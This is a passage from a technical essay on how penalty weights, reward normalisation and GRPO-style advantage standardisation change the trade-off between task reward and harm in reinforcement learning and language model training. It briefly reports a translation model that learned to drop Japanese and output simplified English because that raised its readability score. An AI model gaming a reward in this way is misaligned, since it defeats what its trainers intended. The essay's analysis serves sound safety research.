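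|---|---|---|
| R − 2H | Original | Original |
| 10R − 20H | Same as for R − 2H | Ten times that of R − 2H |
| R − 0.2H | May accept more harm | Task reward as in R − 2H, smaller penalty |
| 10R − 2H | Same as for R − 0.2H | Ten times that of R − 0.2H |

R − 2H and 10R − 20H have the same optimal policies, so if agents trained on them behave differently, and the difference is too large to be chance, the cause must be the learning process. This matters in practice because a designer who multiplies the task reward by ten and then follows Proposition 1(b) gets 10R − 20H, and training on it may produce a different agent than training on R − 2H.

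A sweep over λ changes only the penalty's weight, comparing objectives such as R − 2H and R − 0.2H. The AUP, SafeLife and drone sweeps therefore can't show how a trained agent would respond to a larger task reward. Neither can the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, who rescaled only the harm. Abdolmaleki and colleagues made the energy penalty ten times larger in their humanoid experiment and found no weight that worked. A weight about ten times smaller would have restored the original objective, so either they didn't try a small enough weight, or the larger numbers made it harder for the humanoid to learn.

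## Can normalising the rewards give the weight a fixed meaning?

A reward has no natural unit, but a designer could make one by normalising, which means dividing each reward by a statistic of its own values before adding the rewards together. The result is the same whether the original numbers were in ones or in thousands, so the weight's meaning no longer depends on that choice of scale. It depends instead on the statistic, and so usually on which options the designer includes when calculating it.

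### Three possible units

Suppose an agent chooses among several options, and write u(x) for the expected total reward of option x. One possible unit is the range,

(u(x) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min),

where u_max and u_min are the best and worst totals the agent can attain. The best option then scores 1 and the worst 0. Another is the standard deviation,

(u(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average over all options and σ measures how far options typically lie from that average. A designer can also divide by the value of a reference action r:

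u(x) / u(r).

Both rules remove scale and shift, so replacing u with cu + b, where c is positive, doesn't change the normalised rewards. In the range formula, b cancels from both differences, leaving c(u(x) − u_min) divided by c(u_max − u_min), so c cancels too. With the standard deviation, the average becomes cμ + b, and every option's distance from it is multiplied by c, as is σ, so their ratio stays the same.

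The reference formula becomes (cu(x) + b)/(cu(r) + b), which in general matches the old value only if b is zero. An option worth 6 counts as three reference actions if the reference action is worth 2. Adding 2 to both makes it 8/4, or two reference actions. To remove the shift as well, the designer needs a second reference point, such as doing nothing (∅):

(u(x) − u(∅)) / (u(r) − u(∅)).

Here b cancels within each difference and c cancels in the ratio.

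None of the three rules removes a constant added to every step, because it raises longer options by more.

### The unit in AUP

AUP penalises the agent for changing how much auxiliary reward it can still collect, and this penalty already includes a unit of this kind. Turner and colleagues divide the raw penalty, Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, by a term called SCALE. In their experiments SCALE was the total value of doing nothing, ΣQᵢ(s, ∅), but a designer can also set it to the raw penalty of some mild action.

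The next table shows a case with one auxiliary reward, an endless task and γ = 0.9, so adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 10 to every value.

| | Original | Auxiliary reward × 10 | 1 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after doing nothing | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Value after the mild action | 9 | 90 | 19 |
| Value after the action in question | 6 | 60 | 16 |
| Penalty ÷ value of doing nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
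| Penalty ÷ penalty of the mild action | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Dividing by the value of doing nothing removes the effect of rescaling the auxiliary reward, but not the effect of adding a constant to it. The constant added here halves the penalty, just as halving λ would. A constant of −1 would make the divisor zero, and Turner and colleagues allow this divisor only if all auxiliary rewards are positive.

Their Proposition 1(a) covers the general case. Replacing every auxiliary reward Rᵢ by cRᵢ + b turns Qᵢ into cQᵢ + b/(1 − γ). The penalty consists of differences, so the constant cancels and the penalty is multiplied by c. If SCALE is also a penalty, it is multiplied by c too, so the ratio of penalty to SCALE doesn't change. If SCALE is the value of doing nothing, it becomes c · SCALE + nb/(1 − γ) for n auxiliary rewards, and the ratio stays the same only when b is zero.

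As with part (b) of the proposition, the proof assumes that the agent collects the constant forever. Suppose an action ends the episode, after which the agent collects nothing. Its raw penalty is 10 with the original rewards and 20 with the added constant. Dividing by the penalty for a mild action still gives 10 and 20, but dividing by the value of doing nothing gives 1 in both cases. So for actions that end the episode, dividing by the value of doing nothing removes the shift, although it usually doesn't.

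SCALE also varies from state to state. The agent's penalty for a loss of 4 is 0.4λ in a state where doing nothing is worth 10, but 0.2λ where that is worth 20.

Neither divisor affects the task reward. With the mild action as the unit, λ is the amount of task reward the agent gives up to avoid one mild action's worth of impact, so it still depends on the scale of the task reward. To remove this dependence, the designer would have to normalise the task reward too, for instance by the difference in reward between completing the task and doing nothing. The AUP experiments already had such a unit, because completing the task was worth exactly 1.

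### An option the agent never takes

Normalising both terms by their ranges makes the weight independent of their units, but causes a problem when the list of options changes. Suppose an agent chooses among A, B and C, and maximises normalised task reward minus 0.3 times normalised harm. The designer then adds another option, E, which achieves nothing and does great harm.

| Option | Task reward | Harm | Score without E | Score with E |
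|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 10 | – | −0.3 |

Without E, the agent chooses B and harms nobody. Adding E makes it switch to A, even though E has the lowest score, so the agent would never choose it. The switch happens because A's harm was the worst possible before E was added and is now a tenth of the worst possible.

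In the original units, a weight w on normalised harm is equivalent to a penalty coefficient of

λ = w · (range of task reward) / (range of harm).

Adding E lowers this coefficient from 3 to 0.3. Option A brings 2 more units of task reward than B for 1 unit of harm, so the agent chooses A whenever the coefficient is below 2. An E with a harm of only 1.6 would also have lowered it below 2. Giving a cleaning robot a stronger arm that can do much worse damage could therefore make the robot more careless about scratches.

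Adding an option with a low task reward can also make the agent more cautious. If the designer had instead added an option with a task reward of −90 and no harm, the range of task rewards would have grown from 10 to 100 and the coefficient from 3 to 30.

Normalising by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of 0.3 on harm, the coefficient is about 2.75 without E and 0.32 with it, so adding E again makes the agent switch from B to A. An agent that maximises R − λH with a fixed λ never switches this way, because its scores for A and B don't depend on E.

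Normalisation can also remove a common unit that already exists. In Craft World, both agents lose 1 point for roughly every step. If we normalise over only the three learned policies, the acting agent's returns have a range of 9 and the second agent's a range of 98. Equal weights on the normalised returns then amount to a caring weight of 9/98 on the original returns. The acting agent would value a step of the second agent's time at about an eleventh of its own, because the choice of policy affects the second agent more.

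### The argument for equal say

Philosophers have studied normalisation in work on moral uncertainty. A person who isn't sure which moral theory is correct could rate each option by every theory and add up the ratings, weighted by their credence in each theory, which is how probable they think it is. Like the rewards of two agents, the ratings from different theories have no common unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that the best unit is the standard deviation of each theory's ratings. They call this variance normalisation, since the variance is the standard deviation squared.

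They start from a principle of equal say, which holds that two theories a person finds equally plausible should have equal influence on that person's decisions. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we assume the two theories' ratings agree for worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism settles almost every real decision about population size, even for someone who finds it much less plausible. If we instead assume they agree for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism settles almost all of those decisions.

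Range normalisation can also fail to give theories equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory classes almost every option as either forbidden or permitted, so the difference between lying and not lying covers its full range. Saving a family covers only a minute part of the utilitarian range. Under range normalisation, Sophie therefore mustn't lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

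Their case for the standard deviation uses geometry. With n options, a theory's ratings are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on the decision, and such theories form a straight line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a theory's say by its distance from that line. The nearest point on the line gives every option the theory's average rating μ, so the distance is

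√(Σ(u(x) − μ)²) = √n · σ.

Because n is the same for every theory, equal distances mean equal standard deviations. If one theory rates two options −4 and 1, and another rates them 3 and 4, we must multiply the second theory's ratings by five to give both theories the same standard deviation.

This result depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. If distance is the largest gap in any coordinate, the same argument supports normalising by the range. If it is the sum of the gaps, the argument supports normalising by the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that geometry alone isn't enough to choose between these.

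Their other argument is about how much a theory gains when the person's credence in it rises slightly. The increase matters only if it reverses the ranking of two options. If the person starts with no idea how credence will be divided, the chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between the theory's ratings of the two options. The gain from a reversal, by the theory's own standard, is that gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and summing the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support.

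### Which options count?

Calculating a standard deviation requires a list of options and a weight for each, and these choices can greatly change the effect of a harm penalty. Suppose the options are equally weighted, each does either 1 unit of harm or none, and a fraction p of them is harmful. The standard deviation of harm is then √(p(1 − p)). One unit of harm equals about ten standard deviations if 1% of the options are harmful, but only two if half are. With the same spread of task rewards, an agent would therefore count the same injury five times as heavily in a safe place as in a dangerous one.

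Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow rules, which normalise separately within each decision, from broad rules, which normalise once across all the decisions a person might face. (Some training methods for language models normalise within a small group of answers, which is a narrow rule.) Narrow rules make every decision equally important to every theory. They also produce cycles. Suppose a person has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories, which give A, B and C these ratings:

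| Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule can use only which of them each theory rates higher. The person therefore picks B over A and C over B, each with 0.7 of the credence in favour, but picks A over C with 0.6. An agent serving three bystanders with these caring weights would make the same cyclic choices.

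In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) shows that a narrow rule can lead to a plan that is worse by the standards of every theory. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will raise one of them to 60%, after which they must choose between going up and going down. Going up is worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 4 on both. Normalisation gives each theory's better option a value of 1 and its worse option a value of 0, so going up wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it. By that theory's standard, the plan to go up is therefore worth 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from going down.

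A broad rule, which covers all possible options, can avoid this result, but Gustafsson finds other faults with it. The variance of an unbounded theory such as total utilitarianism is undefined over all possible options unless they have suitable weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting them by the person's fundamental prior credences, those held before any evidence. Gustafsson thinks it implausible that what someone should do now depends on their past priors, and he cites Pivato's complaint that the weights are ad hoc. An agent with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 has only finite values, but its designer still has to choose the options' weights.

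Gustafsson also objects that adding a duplicate of an existing option can change the variance among the available options. In the example with A, B and C, normalising by the standard deviation with a weight of 0.2 gives a penalty coefficient of 1.83, so the agent chooses the harmful option A. Listing C twice raises the coefficient to 2.10, and the agent chooses B. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation, because they change neither the best value nor the worst.

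### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalisation to agents that act step by step. Their agent has a separate reward function for each moral theory and a fixed credence in each. They tested it in grid-world versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is heading for X people and the agent can divert it towards one other person. The utilitarian reward is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological reward counts only harm the agent causes, so it is −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing.

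If the agent adds the two rewards at equal credence, it diverts the trolley when X is above 2. Multiplying the deontological reward by 10 leaves that theory's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to 11. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and found that the scale strongly affected what the agents did. With variance voting, the results were the same on both scales.

Variance voting has to settle which numbers the variance describes when each action affects later choices. Ecoffet and Lehman use Qᵢ(s, a), the total of reward i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and afterwards follows its actual policy. With k actions in each state and an average value of μᵢ(s), they define

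σᵢ² = E[(1/k) · Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²],

where E averages over the states the agent encounters. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where Cᵢ is its credence in theory i. The small constant ε, set to 0.000001, prevents division by zero when a theory rates all actions equally. Multiplying a reward by c multiplies Qᵢ, μᵢ and σᵢ by c, so the scale cancels unless σᵢ is tiny. At σᵢ = 0.001, ε reduces the theory's influence by about 29%.

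The values must reflect what the agent will actually do, not what would be best by each theory. In another version of the problem, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to the man's guard. Ordinary Q-learning calculates each theory's values as if later actions will be the best ones for that theory. The utilitarian values therefore strongly favour the lie, as if the push will follow. But deontology outweighs utilitarianism at the next step, so the agent often lied and saved nobody. This almost never happened when the values were based on the agent's actual policy.

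Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with Nash voting, in which a separate learner for each theory spends a fixed budget of votes. In the basic trolley problem, the Nash agent followed the theory with more credence whatever the value of X, while the variance agent diverted the trolley more readily as X grew. In a problem with a third option that was second best under both theories, only the variance agent reliably chose this compromise.

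The variance agent can take the size of X into account because σᵢ is an average over many episodes, in which X varied at random from 1 to 10. Its decisions therefore depend on the problems it is trained on. In a simplified version with one decision per episode, the formula gives one deontological violation the same weight as harm to about 5.2 people, so at equal credence the agent diverts the trolley when X is above 6.2. If X had varied from 1 to 100, the threshold would have been about 58, and the agent would no longer divert a trolley heading for 30 people.

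### What still went wrong

In a "doomsday" version, the agent has an extra action worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Neither theory favours this action, but adding it made the variance agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. In the simplified version, the extra action raises the threshold for diverting from 5.2 people to about 31, so at equal credence the agent never diverts a trolley from ten people or fewer. Most of the utilitarian variance now comes from the doomsday action, which leaves utilitarianism with little influence on whether the agent diverts the trolley.

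Removing doomsday from the list would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it would have to go back on the list if the agent had even a little credence in a theory that favoured it. Nash voting was unaffected by the extra action. Ecoffet and Lehman link variance voting's failure to Arrow's theorem, by which a deterministic voting rule can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates every result. Variance voting respects unanimity, so it can't always ignore irrelevant options. A sum with fixed coefficients does both, but only because someone has fixed the units beforehand.

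The weights may also never settle. The agent's policy determines which states it visits, those states determine each σᵢ, and each σᵢ affects the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a task in which two theories with equal credence imply different first actions. Taking either action leads to states that give slightly more influence to the theory that implies the other, so the agent alternates forever. They suggest an algorithm that could settle on choosing at random, but they do not test it.

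All their agents did converge with variance voting except in the guard problem, where training wavered around a stable result. The evidence is limited because each result comes from one training run in a small grid. For unstable runs, the researchers showed whichever result they judged closest to equilibrium. The results demonstrate the doomsday failure, which also follows from the formula, but they don't show how often such failures would occur in larger environments.

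### Whose stakes count equally?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say shows anything about how they really compare. They suggest that a designer might do it anyway, out of fairness or because no true comparison exists. Those reasons are easier to accept for rival moral theories than for a harm penalty or a bystander's reward. If one bystander risks a short delay and another risks losing a hand, normalising each person's reward by its range gives the delay and the loss of the hand the same weight. A designer who normalises this way is assuming, without argument, an interpersonal comparison on which the two harms matter equally.

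The designer makes a similar assumption when weighing harm against the task. With range normalisation and a weight of 1, the worst attainable harm counts exactly as much as the difference between the best and worst results of the task. A robot would therefore give up the entire task to avoid scratching a table in a workshop where it can do nothing worse, and would give up no more than that to avoid killing a patient in a hospital.

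## What happens to penalty weights when language models are trained on several rewards?

Researchers who train language models often score each answer in several ways, such as for helpfulness and for harm, and combine the scores in a weighted sum like R − λH. A program usually learns both R and H from people's judgements. A popular training method then rescales the total separately for each prompt, which makes λ cancel on some prompts.

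### Where a learned reward gets its unit

To learn a reward, researchers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually another language model, to give each answer a score that fits these choices. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, describe the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

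P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and 500 to every score for another doesn't change any probability, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

The formula does, by contrast, fix the scale. A score difference of 2.2 means people pick the better answer 90% of the time. But this scale depends on an assumption about how noisy people's choices are. A more general formula multiplies the difference by β, the same number that sets how strongly a Boltzmann-rational agent favors better options, and the Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. If people really choose with β = 2, the program learns scores twice as far apart as the true ones.

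Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind determine every step's reward when people compare trajectory fragments of any length (Theorem 3.8). When people compare only whole trajectories, the choices leave an unknown constant k in every return (Theorem 3.9). A language model's answer is a whole trajectory that starts from a prompt, and people compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own k.

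Both theorems determine the reward's scale, but only because they take β as known. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine only β times the reward. Without noise, multiplying the reward by a positive number would change none of the comparisons, so the scale comes from people's inconsistency. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results rely heavily on the exact form of this inconsistency. If raters never disagree about a pair of answers, no finite difference between the two rewards fits best, and the learned difference depends on when training stops.

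Two reward models therefore have no common unit, even if researchers train both in the same way. Suppose answer A is more helpful and answer B is less harmful. Helpfulness raters choose A 90% of the time, a difference of 2.2, and harm raters choose B 75% of the time, a difference of 1.1. R − λH then favours B only if λ is above 2. If the company gives its harm raters clearer guidelines, they might choose B 95% of the time. The difference in harm would grow to 2.9 because the raters agree more often, even though the answers are no more harmful than before, and B would win at any λ above 0.75.

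Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness. Their baseline adds the two scores with equal weight and subtracts a penalty when the language model moves away from its starting point. A designer also has to weigh this penalty against the rewards, because multiplying both rewards by 10 would have the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker.

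### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and it has become one of the standard ways to train language models on rewards. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each receives a total reward r. The program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r).

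The result is the answer's advantage, A. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to A. GRPO uses the group mean to estimate the expected reward, while other methods train a second network to do this.

Adding a constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, so the unknown constant for each prompt cancels out. Multiplying the total reward by a positive number doesn't change them either. But if a designer multiplies only R by 10, the harm penalty still loses nine tenths of its weight relative to R.

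To see how much each term contributes, write z_R for an answer's task reward after subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ_R, and z_H for its harm after the same treatment. With r = R − λH and a standard deviation of σ for the total,

A = (σ_R/σ) · z_R − (λσ_H/σ) · z_H.

The weight on standardised harm is λσ_H/σ. Harm therefore has more influence than the task whenever λσ_H is larger than σ_R, whatever the designer meant λ to express. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weight for a general cost.

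*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures this influence by the correlation between each reward and the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards in a very large group, this correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage hardly reflects the first reward.

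Dividing by σ scales both terms equally, so it does not cause this imbalance. Ichihara and colleagues prove that Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, can also rank answers differently after someone rescales one of the rewards. The division does change how much one prompt counts compared with another.

### Prompts on which λ cancels

Suppose all the answers to an easy prompt are correct and earn the same task reward. Only harm then distinguishes them, and

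A = −λ(H − mean(H)) / (λσ_H) = −(H − mean(H)) / σ_H.

The coefficient cancels when a prompt's answers are all correct or all wrong, so λ = 0.001 and λ = 1,000 give the same advantages. Only λ = 0 differs, because the rewards are then equal and the program sets every advantage to zero. In practice, though, many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so an extremely small λ also loses its effect. As a model improves at its task, it will answer more prompts correctly every time, so the size of λ will affect fewer of its updates.

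In *ViRA*, a paper on agents that zoom into photographs, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out an example with a group of 12 correct answers, one of which incurs an extra penalty ε. Such a penalty might be used to discourage needless zooming. The penalized answer lies 11ε/12 below the mean and the others ε/12 above it, which gives a standard deviation of ε√11/12. The penalized answer's advantage is therefore −√11, or about −3.32, however small ε is. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1, so the needless zoom counts more than three times as heavily. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, as some programs do, changes −3.32 to −3.18. Lin and colleagues proved this from the formula and did not test it in training, where they rewarded accuracy alone.

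A wrong answer can also get an advantage of −3.32 if it is the only wrong one in its group. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group are correct. For a group of 12, its formulas give the following values.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
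|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 11 | 0.30 | −3.32 |

The table also applies to harm when all answers tie on the task and each is either harmful or harmless. One mild insult among 12 answers gets −3.32, and so does one recipe for a poison. The advantage depends on how rare the harmful answer is in its group, not on how severe the harm is. A lone harmful answer gets −2.65 in a group of 8 and −7.94 in a group of 64. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a single correct answer scored 1 among others scored 0. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages nearly 3 times larger in groups of 8, and up to about 10 times larger in groups of 64 to 128.

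The division can erase a trade-off across prompts. Suppose a shortcut raises the task reward by 1 on half the prompts and causes 1 unit of harm on the other half, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. Under R − λH, the shortcut is worth taking if λ is below 1. But if half the answers in each group use it, GRPO gives those answers an advantage of +1 on the prompts where it helps and −1 on the prompts where it harms. These cancel whether λ is 0.01 or 100, so the model learns neither to use the shortcut in the first case nor to avoid it in the second.

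### Normalising each reward first

Ichihara and colleagues propose a simple change, which they call MO-GRPO. Their method standardises each reward within the group and only then adds them, so the advantage for a task reward and a harm penalty is

A = z_R − z_H.

Multiplying either term alone by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, now changes nothing. Ichihara and colleagues prove this for any number of rewards. They also prove that when K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards.

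They tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. A model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually Japanese altogether. In one example, it returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The table gives the results for a small Llama model. The last column shows how another language model judged both accuracy and readability against the untrained version.

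| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With two other starting models, GRPO did improve on the untrained version, but MO-GRPO improved on it more. For one model, MO-GRPO won 76.8% of comparisons and GRPO won 66.0%; for the other, the figures were 88.8% and 53.0%. Giving the rewards equal influence evidently suited this task, but it is less clear that a designer would want helpfulness and harm to have equal influence.

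Ichihara and colleagues also tested an agent that repeatedly chooses among 50 options. Three rewards carried random noise with standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1, and MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. All three rewards favoured the same option on average, so the agent faced no trade-off between them. The experiment shows that a noisy reward can dominate the others during learning, which is a separate problem from a penalty with the wrong weight.

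MO-GRPO has no weights, but a designer can add one by using z_R − w · z_H. The weight w then states how many standard deviations of task reward offset one standard deviation of harm, among the answers the model currently writes to that prompt. In the original units, this corresponds to a penalty coefficient of

λ = w · σ_R/σ_H.

This λ differs between prompts and changes as the model learns. If all answers to a prompt are nearly harmless, σ_H is tiny and λ is therefore huge. In the terms used for moral uncertainty, setting λ this way is a narrow rule, because it normalises within each decision.

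### Multipliers that affect one another

Girgis and colleagues study a method in which the program adjusts the multipliers itself. The designer sets a limit on how often the model may break each rule, and the program raises a rule's multiplier when the model exceeds that limit. This works only if a higher multiplier makes the model follow that rule more closely. In GRPO, a higher multiplier may also affect the model's other goals, because all the terms share one denominator.

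A driving model might have one penalty for collisions and another for leaving the road. On some prompts, the answers differ only in these two penalties, which are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. On other prompts, the answers differ only in how much progress the car makes. If both penalty multipliers are 1, the weight on standardised road-leaving is 1/√2, or 0.71. Raising the collision multiplier to 5 reduces that weight to 1/√26, or 0.20, while progress keeps a weight of 1 on its own prompts. Staying on the road now has less weight relative to making progress, although neither of their multipliers changed.

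Theorem 4.1 of Girgis and colleagues gives the general formula for this interference. To address it, they standardise each term before applying the multipliers, as Ichihara and colleagues do. Each multiplier then changes only its own term, except that they make all the multipliers sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others. They acknowledge that standardising first does not exactly preserve the original objective, in which the multipliers apply to the raw rewards and costs.

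In one experiment, researchers used fixed reward weights to train a vision-language model to plan a car's path on recorded scenes. They compared equal weights for four goals with weights that put 80% on staying within the drivable area. The table shows how often the car stayed within that area.

| Method | Equal weights | 80% on the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Add rewards, then standardise | 62.5% | 64.3% |
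| Standardise rewards, then add | 66.1% | 76.5% |

More than tripling the weight barely affected the model when the program added the rewards before standardising them, but made a clear difference when it standardised them before adding. All four models with fixed weights did worse than the model they started from, which had learned to drive by supervised training on examples and stayed within the area 78.9% of the time. Adjusting the multipliers during training raised this to 88.7% when adding first and 92.8% when standardising first, still below the 99% target.

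When the program added the rewards before standardising them, the car still missed the target even though the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, and its progress score kept rising. The cancellation described above could explain this. On prompts where all the planned paths stay within the drivable area, the progress reward determines the advantages at full strength, however small its multiplier. If the program standardises first, a small multiplier still reduces the progress reward's effect on those prompts.

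Girgis and colleagues found a similar difference in mathematics. They rewarded short answers and set the program to raise the penalty for mistakes whenever the model made too many. When the program added the terms before standardising them, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 73.1% of questions correctly and averaged about 120 tokens per answer. When the program standardised each term before adding them, the model answered 88.7% correctly and averaged about 257 tokens. PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that uses a second network to estimate expected reward, reached 89.1% with longer answers, so standardising first seems to fix a weakness in GRPO more than it improves on earlier methods.

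In a small grid world with lava, adding before standardising produced the more cautious agent. Its rate of stepping on lava fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, although the designers allowed 1%. Standardising before adding let the rate rise towards that limit. The learned multipliers in the cautious run were small, so they were a misleading measure of how strongly the agent avoided lava.

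### Changing only the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum of the raw rewards and change only what the program divides it by. For a task reward and a harm penalty, their advantage is

A = (r − mean(r)) / √(2 + 2ρ),

where r = R − λH and ρ is the correlation within the group between R and −H. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator.) If the answers tie on one of the two terms, the denominator is 1. Correlations have no units, so the denominator no longer depends on the scale of either reward or on λ. The numerator still does. With this method, λ remains the amount of task reward that offsets one unit of harm, and a designer who rescales R must still correct it.

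The next table compares the formulas on a group of 12 answers in which one correct answer does some harm. Each correct answer earns a task reward of 1, and the penalty λH subtracts either 0.01 or 10 from the harmful one's reward. The entries are the harmful answer's calculated advantage.

| Method | All correct, loses 0.01 | All correct, loses 10 | Six correct, loses 0.01 | Six correct, loses 10 |
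|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −3.32 | −3.32 | 0.98 | −3.26 |
| MO-GRPO | −3.32 | −3.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| CorrGRPO | −0.01 | −9.17 | 0.42 | −7.33 |

MO-GRPO treats a trivial harm and a serious one alike in both groups. When six answers are correct, it gives wrong answers an advantage of −0.70, which is higher than the advantage of a correct answer with a negligible flaw. Giving harm a weight of 0.1 would raise the flawed answer's advantage to 0.67, but the seriously harmful answer, which loses 10, would also get 0.67, so training would make it more likely. GRPO distinguishes the two harms only when the task rewards differ, while CorrGRPO distinguishes them in both groups.

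CorrGRPO has a weakness of its own when the most useful answers are also the most harmful. If all the correct answers do the same amount of harm and the incorrect ones do none, ρ is −1 and only the tiny constant remains in the denominator. Suppose six answers earn 1 for the task and lose 0.5 for harm, while the other six earn and lose nothing. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages are +2,500 and −2,500, unless another part of the program limits them. Ordinary GRPO would give +1 and −1.

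Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO mainly on rewards that support one another. In their coding experiment, a program can earn the reward for passing all tests only if it also compiles and runs. After training on seven such rewards with CorrGRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of 228 test problems, compared with 15.8% after training with GRPO. Across four sets of coding problems, the average gain over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on model size. They also report improvements in agent security, which comes closer to a trade-off between usefulness and harm because a model has to resist malicious instructions without refusing legitimate requests.

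Lin and colleagues use another method that avoids dividing by a group's own standard deviation. They subtract the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward, then divide every advantage in a training batch by the same number. In their example, before this division, the costly answer gets −ε and a wrong answer in a half-correct group gets −6/11, or about −0.55. With ε = 0.01, the wrong answer counts about 55 times as heavily as the costly one, and the division preserves this ratio. Rescaling all the rewards together doesn't change the updates, and λ has the same meaning on every prompt in the batch.

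Dividing within each group can still help a model learn. When accuracy was the only reward, agents trained with that division answered all versions of a photograph correctly more often than agents trained without it (44.0% versus 31.3% at the lowest image resolution, and 59.3% versus 58.7% at the highest). They also zoomed more often and used about twice as many tokens as Lin and colleagues' final agent. A designer might penalise each zoom and use the penalty's weight to control this behaviour, but under GRPO, changing the weight would have no effect on photographs where every answer is correct.

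### Bending the rewards before adding them

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also object that, in a weighted sum, a very harmful answer can score as well as a harmless one if it is helpful enough. They therefore transform a reward r before adding it, in the way economists model diminishing returns. Above a threshold τ, the reward becomes ln(r − τ + 1), so further improvements matter less and less. Below the threshold, it becomes 2(r − τ), which doubles every shortfall. They applied this transformation to the harmlessness score with τ = 0 and left the helpfulness score unchanged. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred the resulting model to the baseline in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

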